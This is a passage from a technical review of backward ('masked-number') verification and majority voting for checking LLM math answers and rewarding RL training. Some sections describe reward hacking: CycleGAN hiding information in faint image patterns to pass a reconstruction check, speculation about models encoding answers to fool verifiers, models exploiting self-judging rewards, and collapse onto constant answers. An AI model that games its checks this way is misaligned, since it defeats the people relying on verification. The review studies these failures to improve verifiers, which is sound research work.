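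Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) also found that combining the two directions helps. In *AgentV-RL*, they trained a 4-billion-parameter model to check solutions forward and backward with Python, and used its scores to pick one solution out of as many as 128. Each direction did well alone, and the two together did best. But the combination used about 8,300 tokens per solution, compared with 4,100 to 4,200 for either direction alone. Accuracy also rose when they sampled more checks of each solution, so part of the benefit may come from the extra computation.

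### More computation, and a judge that sees the solution

BiVerify's results have the same problem, because Zou and colleagues gave the methods the same limit on rounds but not the same amount of computation. They measured the cost per problem with DeepSeek-V4-Flash in ordinary mode.

| System | Model calls | Tokens | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ProgCo* with Python | 22.0 | 1,078,000 | 20.2 |
| AMTFV | 21.3 | 200,000 | 4.0 |
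| BiVerify | 27.8 | 534,000 | 7.2 |

BiVerify uses less computation than *ProgCo* with Python, so extra computation can't explain its much higher accuracy. But it used 2.7 times as many tokens as AMTFV, and there is no figure for the forward check alone. The comparison with voting is even less equal, because the only voting method tested chose among three solutions. It averaged 43.6%, less than the single first answer. A vote over 28 solutions would have been fairer. It would also help to know how well the models do when they can use SymPy and Z3 from the start, since many of the checks solve the problem again with those tools.

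The backward check is less independent than it could be, because the model that carries out the plan sees the solution, even though the model that writes the plan doesn't. *Apodex 1.1* (2026), a report on a system of cooperating agents, warns that a verifier with access to all the earlier work easily adopts the assumptions in it. *ProgCo* with Python did this on the double sum when it fell back on the first solution's argument. Substitution needs only the question and the answer, so hiding the solution from the backward judge would be a simple experiment.

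Of the 1,190 first answers, 421 passed both checks at the first attempt. About 81% of those were right, compared with 45.6% of all first answers, but roughly 80 wrong answers also passed both the backward and the forward check. The checks rejected about 200 of the 543 right first answers, since only about 340 were among the 421 that passed. A filter that discarded every answer that failed would have lost all 200. BiVerify replaced only 22 right answers with wrong ones, because the model usually kept the right answer or came back to it.

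## Why wrong answers pass and right answers fail

Every backward check accepts some wrong answers and rejects some right ones, for different reasons. When the check masks a number in the question, a short derivation shows which errors a better backward solver would avoid and which the question makes unavoidable.

### What a perfect backward solver would do

The derivation is this report's own. Let v be the masked number, and suppose that the question has exactly one right answer, f(x), for every value x that could stand in its place. The right answer to the original question is then f(v). Given a candidate answer a, a perfect backward solver works out which values would lead to it,

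S(a) = {x : f(x) = a},

and returns one of them, or reports that there are none.

If a is wrong, f(v) differs from a, so v is not in S(a). A perfect solver therefore can't return v, and the wrong answer fails the check. If a is right, v is in S(a), but other values may be too, and the solver is certain to return v only if there are no others.

The right answer to "What is the remainder when 47 is divided by 5?" is 2. With the 5 masked, the solver needs a number greater than 2 that divides 45, and 3, 5, 9, 15 and 45 all fit. If the solver picks one of these at random, the check rejects the right answer four times out of five. The wrong answer 3 leads to 4, 11, 22 or 44, never to 5. Masking the 47 would be worse, because infinitely many numbers leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5.

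False passes come from the solver's errors, but false rejections can also come from the question. An irrelevant number, such as Dana's Friday hours, is the extreme case because every value gives the same answer. Rounding has a milder effect. Lana's 72 nickels make nine full stacks of 8, but so would any number from 72 to 79.

The derivation doesn't cover questions with several acceptable answers. It also treats every answer as either right or wrong, which doesn't quite fit the problem about Joan's dimes, where 190 is the right amount in the wrong unit.

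### The same mistake in both directions

A solver that repeats its forward mistake in the backward check, as in the pencil example, can accept the wrong answer and reject the right one. *MetaMath* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) quotes a problem where this could easily happen. Tonya is in an eating contest with 4-ounce hamburgers, and last year's winner ate 84 ounces. How many hamburgers must she eat to beat the winner? A model divided 84 by 4 and answered 21, but that would only tie, so the right answer is 22.

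Suppose we mask the 84. The table shows the whole numbers of ounces that each answer leads back to.

| Candidate answer | "Beat" read correctly | "Beat" read as "match" |
|---|---|---|
| 22 (right) | 84 to 87 | 88 |
| 21 (wrong) | 80 to 83 | 84 |

Under the correct reading, only the right answer can lead to 84, though the solver still has to choose among four values. Under the mistaken reading, the wrong answer always passes and the right one always fails. Repeating the test ten times wouldn't help, because each run would use the same reading.

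Jiang and colleagues come closest to measuring false passes directly. Their models recovered masked numbers about half as often from wrong candidates as from right ones. A perfect solver would almost never recover them from wrong candidates, so nearly all of those recoveries were solver errors. The measurement doesn't separate repeated misreadings from lucky guesses.

Because wrong answers can also pass, recovering the question once is limited evidence that an answer is right. If right answers pass twice as often as wrong ones, a pass doubles the odds that an answer is right. If half of the candidates are right to begin with, two thirds of those that pass are right, and if 80% are right to begin with, the share rises to 89%.

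### Numbers that the solver can find without the answer

A reader can work out some masked numbers from the rest of the question. Deb, Oza and colleagues (2023) studied backward questions as a task in their own right in *Fill in the Blank*, always supplying the right answer. They looked through 50 GSM8K questions that their strongest method had got wrong and found ten in which a reader could fill the blank without the answer. In one, Carla dresses 3/4 of her octuplets in purple and the rest, a masked fraction, in blue, so the fraction is 1/4 whatever the candidate answer is.

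Such leaks can also come from words. One problem in *ReverseMath* is to find how many ways seven people can sit at a round table if no two of "the 3 people Pierre, Rosa, and Thomas" sit together. Masking the 3 doesn't hide it, because a model can still count the names.

When the candidate answer is wrong, these questions contradict themselves. A perfect solver would report that no value fits, but a real one may well ignore the candidate answer and fill in the obvious number. A leak doesn't guarantee a pass, though, since the model in Deb and colleagues' experiment had missed all ten. They examined only failures, so their sample can't show how common leaks are in GSM8K as a whole.

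Guessing has the same effect. If a question masks the number of days in a week, 7 is a good guess whatever the candidate answer is. A model may also have seen a public benchmark question during training and remember the original number. To measure these effects, one could ask the backward question with no answer or a random one and count how often the solver still recovers the number, much as Allamanis and colleagues did for code.

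### When the solver can't work backward

A solver that gets the algebra wrong will rarely produce the masked number by chance, so weak backward ability mostly causes false rejections. Models' backward ability was very weak in 2023. Deb and colleagues masked the second number in each question and gave four models worked examples of the backward task. The table compares the models' accuracy, in percent, on the original and backward questions.

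| Dataset | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5-Turbo | PaLM-2 | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 92.8 → 38.6 | 58.4 → 10.8 | 60.5 → 15.2 | 37.0 → 6.8 |
| SVAMP | 90.5 → 43.9 | 79.1 → 20.4 | 73.7 → 11.2 | 70.3 → 20.3 |
| MultiArith | 97.8 → 54.8 | 97.0 → 14.5 | 95.7 → 6.3 | 89.2 → 11.0 |

Since the models had the right answers, every backward failure here would be a false rejection. A check using a single GPT-4 attempt would have rejected 61% of the right answers on GSM8K.

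Much of the difficulty came from the wording, though. When Deb and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo turn the answer into a statement and replace the blank with x, its backward accuracy rose from 10.8% to 36.1% on GSM8K and from 14.5% to 71.7% on MultiArith. Rewriting the question without an x raised accuracy to only 19.7% and 40.5%. Having software solve the model's equations raised it further, to 48.7% and 84.5%. Self-Verification and FOBAR both use a letter for the unknown, so the figures in the table probably understate how well those checks would work with the same models.

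Yu and colleagues built GSM8K-Backward, a set of 1,270 backward questions, using the formats of Self-Verification and FOBAR. The existing 7-billion-parameter models they tested did much worse on it than on the original GSM8K. In one example, James buys x packs of beef weighing 4 pounds each at $5.50 a pound and spends $110. A model answered that x was 27 instead of 5, so a check using that model would have rejected the correct total of $110.

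Too little training on backward questions seems to be part of the reason. When Yu and colleagues added such questions to their training data, accuracy rose on both test sets. For LLaMA-2-7B, adding them to a mixture of new solutions and reworded problems raised accuracy on the original GSM8K from 60.6% to 64.4%.

Newer models show no such general gap. *ReverseMath* reports results for 20 open models, which each answered every question ten times. The next table gives the average percent accuracy of five of them on original and reversed problems. AgentCoMa is a benchmark that mixes arithmetic with common sense.

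| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AgentCoMa | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 28.2 → 19.0 | 14.9 → 11.8 | 18.3 → 14.8 | 0.0 → 7.9 |
| Llama3.1-70B | 86.5 → 81.8 | 50.4 → 54.1 | 46.8 → 42.5 | 1.1 → 23.2 |
| Gemma3-27B | 95.0 → 96.1 | 79.0 → 75.5 | 59.8 → 56.1 | 16.4 → 43.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 84.1 → 84.7 | 62.2 → 64.5 | 74.9 → 61.9 | 32.1 → 22.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B (distilled) | 96.6 → 96.5 | 69.0 → 74.2 | 75.0 → 60.5 | 41.8 → 28.9 |

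On GSM8K, the better models now solve reversed problems about as well as the originals. On AIME 2025, the reversed problems were far easier for some models and harder for others, but these differences are unreliable because they come from 30 problems or fewer.

Models can fail the reversed versions of many problems they solve, even when their average accuracy on the two sets is similar. Across all the models, accuracy on MATH-500 was 51.7% for the original problems and 53.9% for the reversed ones, but in 13.5% of cases a model usually solved the original and usually failed the reversed version. These cases make up about a quarter of the problems the models could solve, and in each one a masked-number check would probably reject the model's correct answer.

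These figures also make an ordinary check look better than it is, because another model had rewritten and screened the reversed problems, and the program retried any that failed. *ReverseMath* doesn't give separate rates for ambiguous and leaking drafts. It reports only that between 93.3% and 100% of the problems in each benchmark eventually produced an acceptable version. In most of the failures, the program had tried every number in the problem without success, sometimes because of leaks and sometimes because the number didn't matter, as in "1 day I went to …". FOBAR masks every number and keeps all the resulting problems.

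The rewriting also reduced another kind of error. Templates like FOBAR's keep the original question alongside the new one. On GSM8K problems built with such a template, 5.7% of the models' responses gave the original answer, already supplied in the prompt, instead of the masked number. Rewriting the problems lowered this to 1.4%. In one case, the model correctly calculated −1, then changed its answer to the supplied 20 on the grounds that a number of feet couldn't be negative. In a backward check, this error causes a correct answer to be rejected.

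### What the backward solver sees

The methods differ in how much of the original reasoning reaches the backward solver.

| Method | What the backward solver sees | What it recovers | How the method judges a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Verification | rest of the question, final answer as a statement | each number in turn | exact match, counted over repeated samples |
| FOBAR | rest of the question, final answer | each number in turn | exact match, counted and combined with votes |
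| RCoT | written solution | whole question | a model compares lists of conditions |
| PRP | rest of the question, final answer | one random number | exact match |
| ProCo | rest of the question, final answer | one key number or phrase | exact match for numbers, a model's judgment for phrases |
| CCQA | written solution | whole question | similarity of wording and sentence vectors |
| FLIP | whole response | whole instruction | share of words in common |
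| DuPO, mathematics | rest of the question, final answer | each number that survives the filter | exact match |
| DuPO, translation | translation | whole original sentence | overlap in wording (BLEU) |
| BiVerify, backward check | question, final answer and written solution | nothing; it tests constraints | a model's verdict, with results from software |

A solver that sees only the final answer can't copy the masked number from the solution, but it needs the rest of the question, so only a small piece can be masked. Deb and colleagues tried masking a whole phrase in 100 GSM8K questions. In one question, a football team played 22 games and won 8 more than it lost, and the answer is that it won 15. When the phrase about winning 8 more was masked, the model filled the gap with the answer, "They won 15 games".

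The researchers accepted any phrase that made the question lead to the supplied answer, so this counted as correct. Of the 22 questions that GPT-3.5-Turbo got right with a plain chain of thought, 14 were of this kind. The rule would be useless for checking answers, because the model could write "They won 14 games" for a candidate answer of 14. Requiring the original phrase would be too strict, because it would reject "They lost 7 games", which completes the question equally well.

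A written solution contains enough information to rebuild the whole question, but it often begins by restating the question's facts. If those facts are all correct and a mistake comes later, the solver can rebuild the question from the opening lines, and the mistake doesn't affect the reconstruction. An ordinary solution can therefore reveal the question without the deliberate repetition that Wang and colleagues tested for in FLIP.

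Even an exact-match comparison can give the wrong result. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) audited the programs that compare answers during reinforcement learning and measured how often they rejected an equivalent answer in a different format. One program rejected 25.4% of the variants with a fraction written differently and 35.1% of those with a square root written differently. Another rejected half of the variants that differed in white space. The audit also found that 16.0% of answers that were off by one were accepted.

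A strict text comparison, such as FOBAR's, would treat 0.5 and 1/2 as different numbers unless a program converted them first. Most masked numbers are plain integers, which cause less trouble.

### How often checks are wrong

Few studies report both error rates for a backward check, but we can work them out for the masked-number check from Han and colleagues' results with GPT-4o on MATH. Their reported accuracy, precision and recall are consistent only if about 53% of the solutions were right, which implies that the check accepted about a quarter of the wrong ones.

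For comparison, *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction* (2025) reports results for models that judged their own solutions without working backward. The last two columns of the table show the share of all answers that were right before the check and the share of accepted answers that were right.

| Check | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Right before | Right among accepted |
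|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked number, GPT-4o, MATH (Han and colleagues) | about 25% | 12% | about 53% | 80% |
| Backward and forward with tools, contest problems (Zou and colleagues) | about 12% | about 37% | 45.6% | about 81% |
| Direct judgment, 8-billion-parameter model, MATH500 (*Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction*) | 34% | 10% | 59.0% | 79.2% |
| Direct judgment, 70-billion-parameter model, MATH500 (same source) | 87% | 0% | 77.0% | 79.4% |

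The models and problems differ too much for a ranking, but the 70-billion-parameter model's judgment was nearly useless as a filter, because it accepted 100 of its 115 wrong answers along with all 385 right ones. The smaller model solved fewer problems but was much better at rejecting its own mistakes. On AIME 2024, though, it rejected all 30 of its answers, including the only right one.

*Verification Mirage* (2026) also found that models leaned heavily towards acceptance when they directly judged their own answers to questions about medical images. After statistical adjustment, the odds of a mistaken verdict were 56 times higher for a wrong answer than for a right one. By contrast, a masked-number check with a weak solver tends to reject any answer, because most failed attempts produce the wrong number. That is safer if the aim is to keep wrong answers out, but it also discards many right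 ones.

Deb and colleagues tested a check in the opposite direction, filling the blank with a number and asking GPT-3.5-Turbo whether the completed question led to the known answer. The model accepted only 7.4% of wrong numbers and rejected 24.1% of right ones. But the researchers made each wrong number by multiplying the right one by between 2 and 10, so the wrong numbers were much easier to reject than a plausible mistake such as Tonya's 21 hamburgers.

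### Checking with a different model

If shared mistakes cause false passes, a second model that tends to make different mistakes should catch more of the wrong answers. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of this idea, covering 37 open models and nine sets of problems. Each verifier saw a question and an answer, reasoned about them and judged the answer correct or incorrect, without working backward from the answer to the question.

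The researchers measured what they call verifier gain:

gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right.

This is how much accuracy would rise if the solver kept trying, with no limit on attempts, until the verifier accepted an answer. In the table above, the gain is about 27 points for the masked-number check and only 2.4 points for the 70-billion-parameter model's direct judgment. Lu and colleagues tested the measure by letting solvers try up to ten times, and the actual improvements closely followed the predicted ones.

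Gains were smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when the verifier came from a different family, such as a Qwen model checking a Llama model. Better solvers were more likely than weaker ones to accept wrong answers from themselves or from models in the same family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. Models also accepted each other's wrong answers more readily when their solutions were more similar, as measured by sentence vectors, even when the models came from different families.

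The strongest models gained almost nothing from checking themselves. One likely reason is that they already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of the DeepSeek models', compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If so, the remaining mistakes are ones the model has already failed to catch once. A backward check by the same model would have to catch these same mistakes, although it at least gives the model a different question to answer.

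It is less clear how far these results apply to masked numbers. A program compares the numbers, so a solver can't favour an answer just because the reasoning looks familiar. The solver can still misread the question in a familiar way, and *ReverseMath* has some evidence that related models fail on the same backward questions. For each pair of models, the researchers took the problems that at least one model solved in the original form but failed in reverse, and calculated the share that both had failed. On MATH-500, the average was 38% for models from the same family and 18% for models from different ones. On GSM8K, the gap was small, 14% against 10%, and could have been due to chance.

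Those models had the right answers, so the overlap concerns false rejections. It suggests that a backward solver from another family could accept some right answers that the first one rejects, provided it is good enough at working backward. But accepting an answer when either solver recovers the number would also let more wrong answers through. Measuring how many would require giving each solver real wrong answers, both its own and other models', and counting how often it recovers the masked number. No one seems to have published such an experiment.

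## Using the checks to filter data and to reward training

A backward check that is good enough for choosing among answers can still fail as a filter for training data or as a reward.

### The same check on easy and hard questions

This table gives illustrative rates for one check on easy questions and on hard ones, where the backward solver also fails more often.

| | Easy questions | Hard questions |
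|---|---|---|
| Answers that are right | 60% | 10% |
| Right answers that pass | 70% | 40% |
| Wrong answers that pass | 10% | 10% |
| Kept out of 100 answers | 42 right, 4 wrong | 4 right, 9 wrong |
| Right among those kept | 91% | 31% |

On hard questions, more than two thirds of the answers that the filter keeps are wrong, even though a right answer is four times as likely to pass as a wrong one. Most of the drop in accuracy occurs because nine in ten answers were wrong before filtering. The weaker backward solver explains only part of it. If 70% of the right answers to hard questions passed too, 44% of the kept answers would be right. For 91% of the kept answers to be right again with the same solver, the false-pass rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.4%.

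Reranking avoids this problem because it compares scores only within a question. Suppose the solver tries ten times to recover the masked number from each answer. On an easy question, it succeeds nine times from the right answer and five times from a wrong one. On a hard question, it succeeds four times from the right answer and once from a wrong one. Reranking picks the right answer to both questions. A filter applies one threshold to both, and any threshold low enough to keep the right answer to the hard question also keeps the wrong answer to the easy one. Keeping only the highest-scoring answer to each question doesn't solve this, because it adds a wrong answer to the data for every question that the model never gets right.

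Sampling more answers to such questions makes it more likely that a wrong one passes. If each wrong answer independently has a 10% chance of passing, at least one of 16 wrong answers passes 81% of the time. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) similarly warn in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* that an incomplete verifier used to choose among candidates can admit more false positives as the number of candidates grows.

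Filtering also changes the mix of questions. From 100 answers to easy questions and 100 to hard ones, the check in the table keeps 46 and 13 respectively, so easy questions grow from half of the data to 78%. Marking with reference answers would also favour easy questions, but a backward check removes questions that are hard to invert as well. With a perfect solver, a right answer to the pencil problem always passes, but a right answer to the question about the remainder of 47 divided by 5 fails four times out of five. A model trained on the filtered data would practise many equations with one unknown and few problems about remainders or rounding.

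### RevThink still needs reference answers

*Reverse Thinking Makes LLMs Stronger Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses backward questions to prepare training data. In its method, RevThink, a large teacher model (Gemini 1.5 Pro) produces examples for a smaller student in four steps.

1. The teacher solves a question, and RevThink keeps the solution only if it reaches the reference answer.
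2. The teacher receives the question and the reference answer and writes a backward question.
3. The teacher solves the backward question.
4. The teacher judges whether the result is consistent with the original question and answer, and RevThink drops the example if it isn't.

RevThink uses the reference answer to mark the solution, write the backward question and judge consistency. Wrong solutions are removed before the backward check, so the check can only catch a faulty backward question or a mistake in solving it. RevThink's results are evidence that backward questions are useful for training, but they don't show that a backward check could replace marking against the reference answer.

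The student learns to solve the original question, write the backward question and solve that too, with equal weight on each task. At test time it only answers the original. Over eight datasets, Mistral-7B's average accuracy rose from 50.6% to 63.2%. When the teacher instead supplied a second correct solution to each question, the average was 57.5%. Most of RevThink's lead came from outside mathematics. On questions about dates, it scored 70.4%, against 49.1% with second solutions, but on GSM8K the scores were 60.9% and 59.1%. With Gemma-7B as the student, RevThink scored slightly lower on GSM8K, 57.2% against 57.4%.

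Within MATH, RevThink's largest gains over ordinary training on the teacher's solutions were in prealgebra, precalculus, and counting and probability. It brought no significant gain in number theory, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the problems being harder to invert. A consistency filter would presumably also keep fewer of those problems. Their main experiments vary what the student learns from each example but always use the filter, so the filter's own contribution is unknown.

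### From a filter to a reward

Filtering sorts answers that already exist, but in reinforcement learning the answers that pass the check affect what the model generates in the next batch, so it matters whether the same wrong answers keep passing.

An idealised calculation shows how much. Suppose training maximises the average reward, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the starting model. The best policy then gives each response y the probability

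π*(y) ∝ π(y) × exp(r(y) / β),

where π(y) is its starting probability and r(y) its average reward. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, use this formula to analyse majority voting, but it holds for any fixed reward. Now take a single question with the rates for hard questions from the table.

- If passing is a matter of luck, every right response passes in 40% of attempts and every wrong one in 10%. Right responses have the higher average reward, and as β shrinks, nearly all the probability moves to them.
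- If the same responses pass every time, they all have a reward of 1, whether they are right or wrong. Their probabilities grow by the same factor, and the share of right answers approaches 31%, as in the filtered data.

The same error rates can therefore lead to a model that is almost always right or one that is wrong two-thirds of the time. A backward solver that sometimes makes algebra mistakes is closer to the first case, and one that always misreads "returns" is closer to the second.

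Measuring a check's error rates before training is not enough to predict whether it will work as a reward. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) simulates a verifier that gives the same reward to correct responses and to "hacked" ones, which are wrong responses that it accepts. The paper compares training runs that began with the same acceptance rate and the same share of hacked responses. In one run, correctness rose briefly and then declined, while in another it rose throughout. The runs differed only in the properties of the responses that the verifier rejected.

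### Details hidden in a map

A response can also pass because it carries the hidden information with it. For example, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained the image system CycleGAN to turn aerial photographs into maps and back, using about 1,000 of each. One photograph showed a pattern of black dots on a white roof. The generated map showed the roof as plain grey, yet the photograph rebuilt from that map had the dots in the right places.

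When the researchers raised the contrast, they found a faint, fine-grained pattern in parts of the map that had looked empty. Adding noise of about 1% of the brightness range almost completely disrupted the reconstruction, and so did ordinary JPEG compression. Many photographs correspond to the same map, so a plain map can't contain enough information to recover one of them exactly. The training loss still penalized inexact recovery, so the networks learned to encode the missing information in details too faint to see.

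The reconstructing network also became more sensitive to hidden signals while the other network was learning to produce them. Chu and colleagues could make the reconstructing network produce a photograph of their choice by adding an invisible pattern to almost any map, and the pattern needed became fainter as training went on.

A solution to the pencil problem can give away the 8 by restating it. Even a bare answer could in principle encode it, for example as 76 with eight zeros after the decimal point, unless a program first converts the answer to a plain number. But such codes should be harder for a language model to learn than for CycleGAN. CycleGAN's training calculates how each pixel affects the reconstruction, whereas GRPO uses one score for a whole response and can reinforce a code only after the model has produced it by chance. In the test of FLIP, word-for-word copying of the instruction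 didn't increase, although that run was short.

He and colleagues saw signs of a language model exploiting its own check when they trained two small Qwen3 models on Countdown, a task in which the model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. A solution earned a reward if the same model judged it correct, and judging only requires evaluating the expression. Around step 200, the rewards became less accurate, which He and colleagues interpret as the model trying to exploit the verifier. Reward accuracy then recovered and settled above 50%, and true accuracy rose throughout. The result also depended on the wording of the check, as the smaller base model learned with only one of two judging prompts.

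Training the policy can change a backward solver that shares its weights, even without any training on backward questions. DuPO trains the model on the original questions, which contain the masked numbers. After several passes through the same data, the model might memorize that each box held 8 pencils and return 8 whatever answer it receives. Every answer would then pass the check. An occasional test with random answers would reveal this problem.

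He et al. class DuPO's reward as external, meaning it doesn't come from the model's own confidence, and argue that external rewards stay reliable as the model improves. A compiler does stay reliable, as does the original 8 that the program uses for comparison, but a solver whose weights change with every update may not. He et al. didn't test DuPO.

### Recon's two precautions

*Recon* (Zhu, Miroyan and colleagues, May 2026) takes precautions against both problems. To predict what a particular person will say or do next, it looks for the reasons behind that person's past actions. One model receives a situation and the person's action and writes a possible reason. A second model receives only the situation and the reason and tries to reproduce the action. A third model scores how closely the two actions match. This score can be used to select among several reasons or as a reward in GRPO.

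The prompt instructs the first model not to state the action, and the second model, the reconstructor, stays frozen during training. Freezing prevents the reconstructor from becoming more sensitive to hidden signals, as CycleGAN's did, but the first model can still learn which wordings work on that particular reconstructor.

The ban on stating the action is also hard to define precisely. In the paper's example, a customer in a café orders orange juice. "I was feeling thirsty" is a poor reason because it would fit a glass of water just as well. "I like orange juice" is a good reason, but it nearly names the order. The ban would be even harder to define in mathematics, since a proper solution to the pencil problem has to use the 8.

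Testing whether a different model can use the reasons helps rule out a private code between two models. Reasons that Recon selected with GPT-5-mini also helped Qwen3-8B, with a 52.4% win rate against reasons written without the reconstruction test. The gain was not statistically significant when Recon selected reasons with Qwen3-8B and GPT-5-mini used them.

The method had mixed results as a reward. Zhu and colleagues trained four models to write reasons for what British prime ministers said in Parliament, always using Qwen3-8B as the reconstructor. The win rate was 70.0% for Qwen3-4B and 56.4% for Llama-3.1-8B, but 50.0% when Qwen3-8B also wrote the reasons. They suggest that the reconstructor could use all the reasons about equally well when they came from the same model, so the rewards differed little. Most backward checks in mathematics use the same model in both directions, so they might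 have this problem too. However, Recon reproduces an action that is already known, so it isn't label-free, and nobody has tested it on mathematics.

### How often the majority is wrong

The main alternative to a backward reward is the majority vote of *TTRL*, a strong baseline. *CoRE* (2026) reports that, across 42 combinations of model and benchmark, training with the majority vote gained an average of 20.4 points over the untrained model. Training with *CoRE*'s own reward, which also compares the reasoning behind the answers, gained 21.7 points.

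A majority vote used as a reward, though, can reinforce a common mistake. *TRUER* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 32 responses, of which 18 share a wrong answer, 10 are right and 4 give other wrong answers. Under GRPO, each of the 18 gets an advantage of 0.88, and the other 14, including all the right ones, get −1.13. The next batch will probably contain more copies of the wrong answer.

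A backward check could help most here. At the illustrative table's rates for easy questions, it would reward about seven of the right responses and two of the wrong ones. But if the 18 responses share a misreading that the backward solver repeats, the check rewards the same 18 as the vote.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two sources of error: the model's most probable answer may be wrong, or a small sample may happen to favour another answer. Taking more samples reduces only the second, so it doesn't fix a wrong majority. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one 40% of the time. A single response is wrong 60% of the time, a majority vote over 33 responses about 88% of the time, and a vote over 101 about 98%.

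Shen and colleagues also measured how often voting assigned the correct reward, which ranged across their training runs from 61.4% for Qwen3-1.7B on AIME 2024 to 95.5% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH500. These percentages overstate how well voting identifies right answers, because giving no reward to a wrong response outside the majority counts as correct. For example, five of 32 responses might share a wrong answer, while one is right and the other 26 are wrong in different ways. In that case 26 of the 32 rewards, or 81%, are correct, although every positive reward goes to a wrong answer. In the MATH500 run, accuracy didn't improve with training, and by the end 82% of the reward errors were positive rewards for wrong responses.

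More accurate rewards don't necessarily make the trained model much more accurate. TRUER trains a separate model on questions with reference answers and uses it to overrule doubtful votes. With Qwen3-1.7B on AMC23, this raised reward accuracy from 74.8% to 89.2%, but the model's own accuracy rose only from 56.1% to 59.4%. Training on the reference answers would have added about 8.5 points to the voting result. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how to overturn popular wrong answers with tools instead of a trained model.

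### When training on votes collapses

Voting also tends to get worse as training continues. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 problems. At first, voting matched or beat training on reference answers. Later, the responses agreed with each other more and more while accuracy fell. Careful tuning delayed this, but training still collapsed after about 1,000 steps even with the most stable settings.

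In the extreme form of this failure, a model could satisfy a majority vote by answering "0" to every problem, as Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observed something similar in *Don't Peek at the Answer*, where models converged on the same final answer across whole batches of different problems. Once all the responses agree, every advantage is zero, so the reward can't correct the model.

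A masked-number check is better at catching a constant answer. If the model answers 0 to the pencil problem, the backward equation is 12x − 20 = 0, which gives x ≈ 1.67 instead of the original 8. The constant answer would pass only if the solver had stopped using the answer it was given.

Surprisingly, collapse was less likely with fewer training problems. He and colleagues' runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable for 600 steps, whereas those with 512 or more showed reward hacking. They suggest that a model can memorise answers to a few problems without changing much else. In one run, they chose 32 problems for which the majority answer was nearly always wrong, and the model improved on AIME 2024 and AMC23 despite the inaccurate rewards. *SARL*, whose reward ignores the answer, also raised benchmark scores.

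*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) traces the effect of size to a direction of change that the problems share. Removing this direction prevented collapse entirely, and restoring it caused collapse again. What the model learns on one problem also generalises to others, and this protective effect may stop additional data from causing collapse.

Collapse may not be inevitable on large sets either. Ye and colleagues rewarded each answer according to its share of the votes but excluded the answer itself from the update, so training could change only the reasoning and formatting around it. Training on 7,500 problems stayed stable for all three models they tested. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 43.3% over nine benchmarks, compared with 41.4% for the best checkpoint trained with ordinary voting and 43.9% for training with reference answers. Excluding the answer would be just as easy with a backward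 reward.

DuPO's backward reward did as well as reference answers after 600 steps. He and colleagues' most stable voting runs were also still working well at 600 steps, though the models and settings differ. DuPO's result therefore doesn't show that a backward reward would last longer than a vote.

### A comparison at equal compute

No study seems to compare a backward reward with voting at equal compute. With 16 responses per question, voting needs no further solutions, while one backward attempt per response brings the total to 32. DuPO's program built about 3.3 backward questions for each original before filtering, and trying each of them once for every response would bring the total to about 69. Responses with identical answers could share results, which would reduce these totals. A fair comparison would therefore give voting 32 to 69 responses per question, or a longer training run with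 16. Neither would correct a majority that is wrong from the start, and the longer run might collapse, so the backward reward could well do better. The comparison would have to follow both methods to the end of training, because reporting only the best checkpoint would hide a collapse.

The closest published comparison is about choosing answers. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (Korman, 2026) trains an inverse model to write the reasoning for a question when given its answer. The model scores a response by calculating the probability of its reasoning, given the question and the response's own answer. This takes one pass over the text, which requires much less compute than generating another solution. Korman compared this score with voting on the same 32 responses from Qwen3-0.6B, using only questions with both right and wrong responses.

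| Questions | Inverse model | Majority voting |
|---|---|---|
| Countdown, all | 96.9% | 75.3% |
| GSM8K, all | 76.5% | 75.4% |
| GSM8K, right answers in the minority | 38.3% | 19.3% |
| GSM8K, right answers in the majority | 92.7% | 99.7% |

The large gain on Countdown has little practical value, because a program can check those answers by evaluating the expression. The overall difference on GSM8K is within the noise. The inverse model doubled the success rate on problems where right answers were in the minority, but it did worse where they were in the majority, which offset most of the gain. Korman also trained it on reference answers, so the score depends on labeled data, and a backward solver without that training might do worse.
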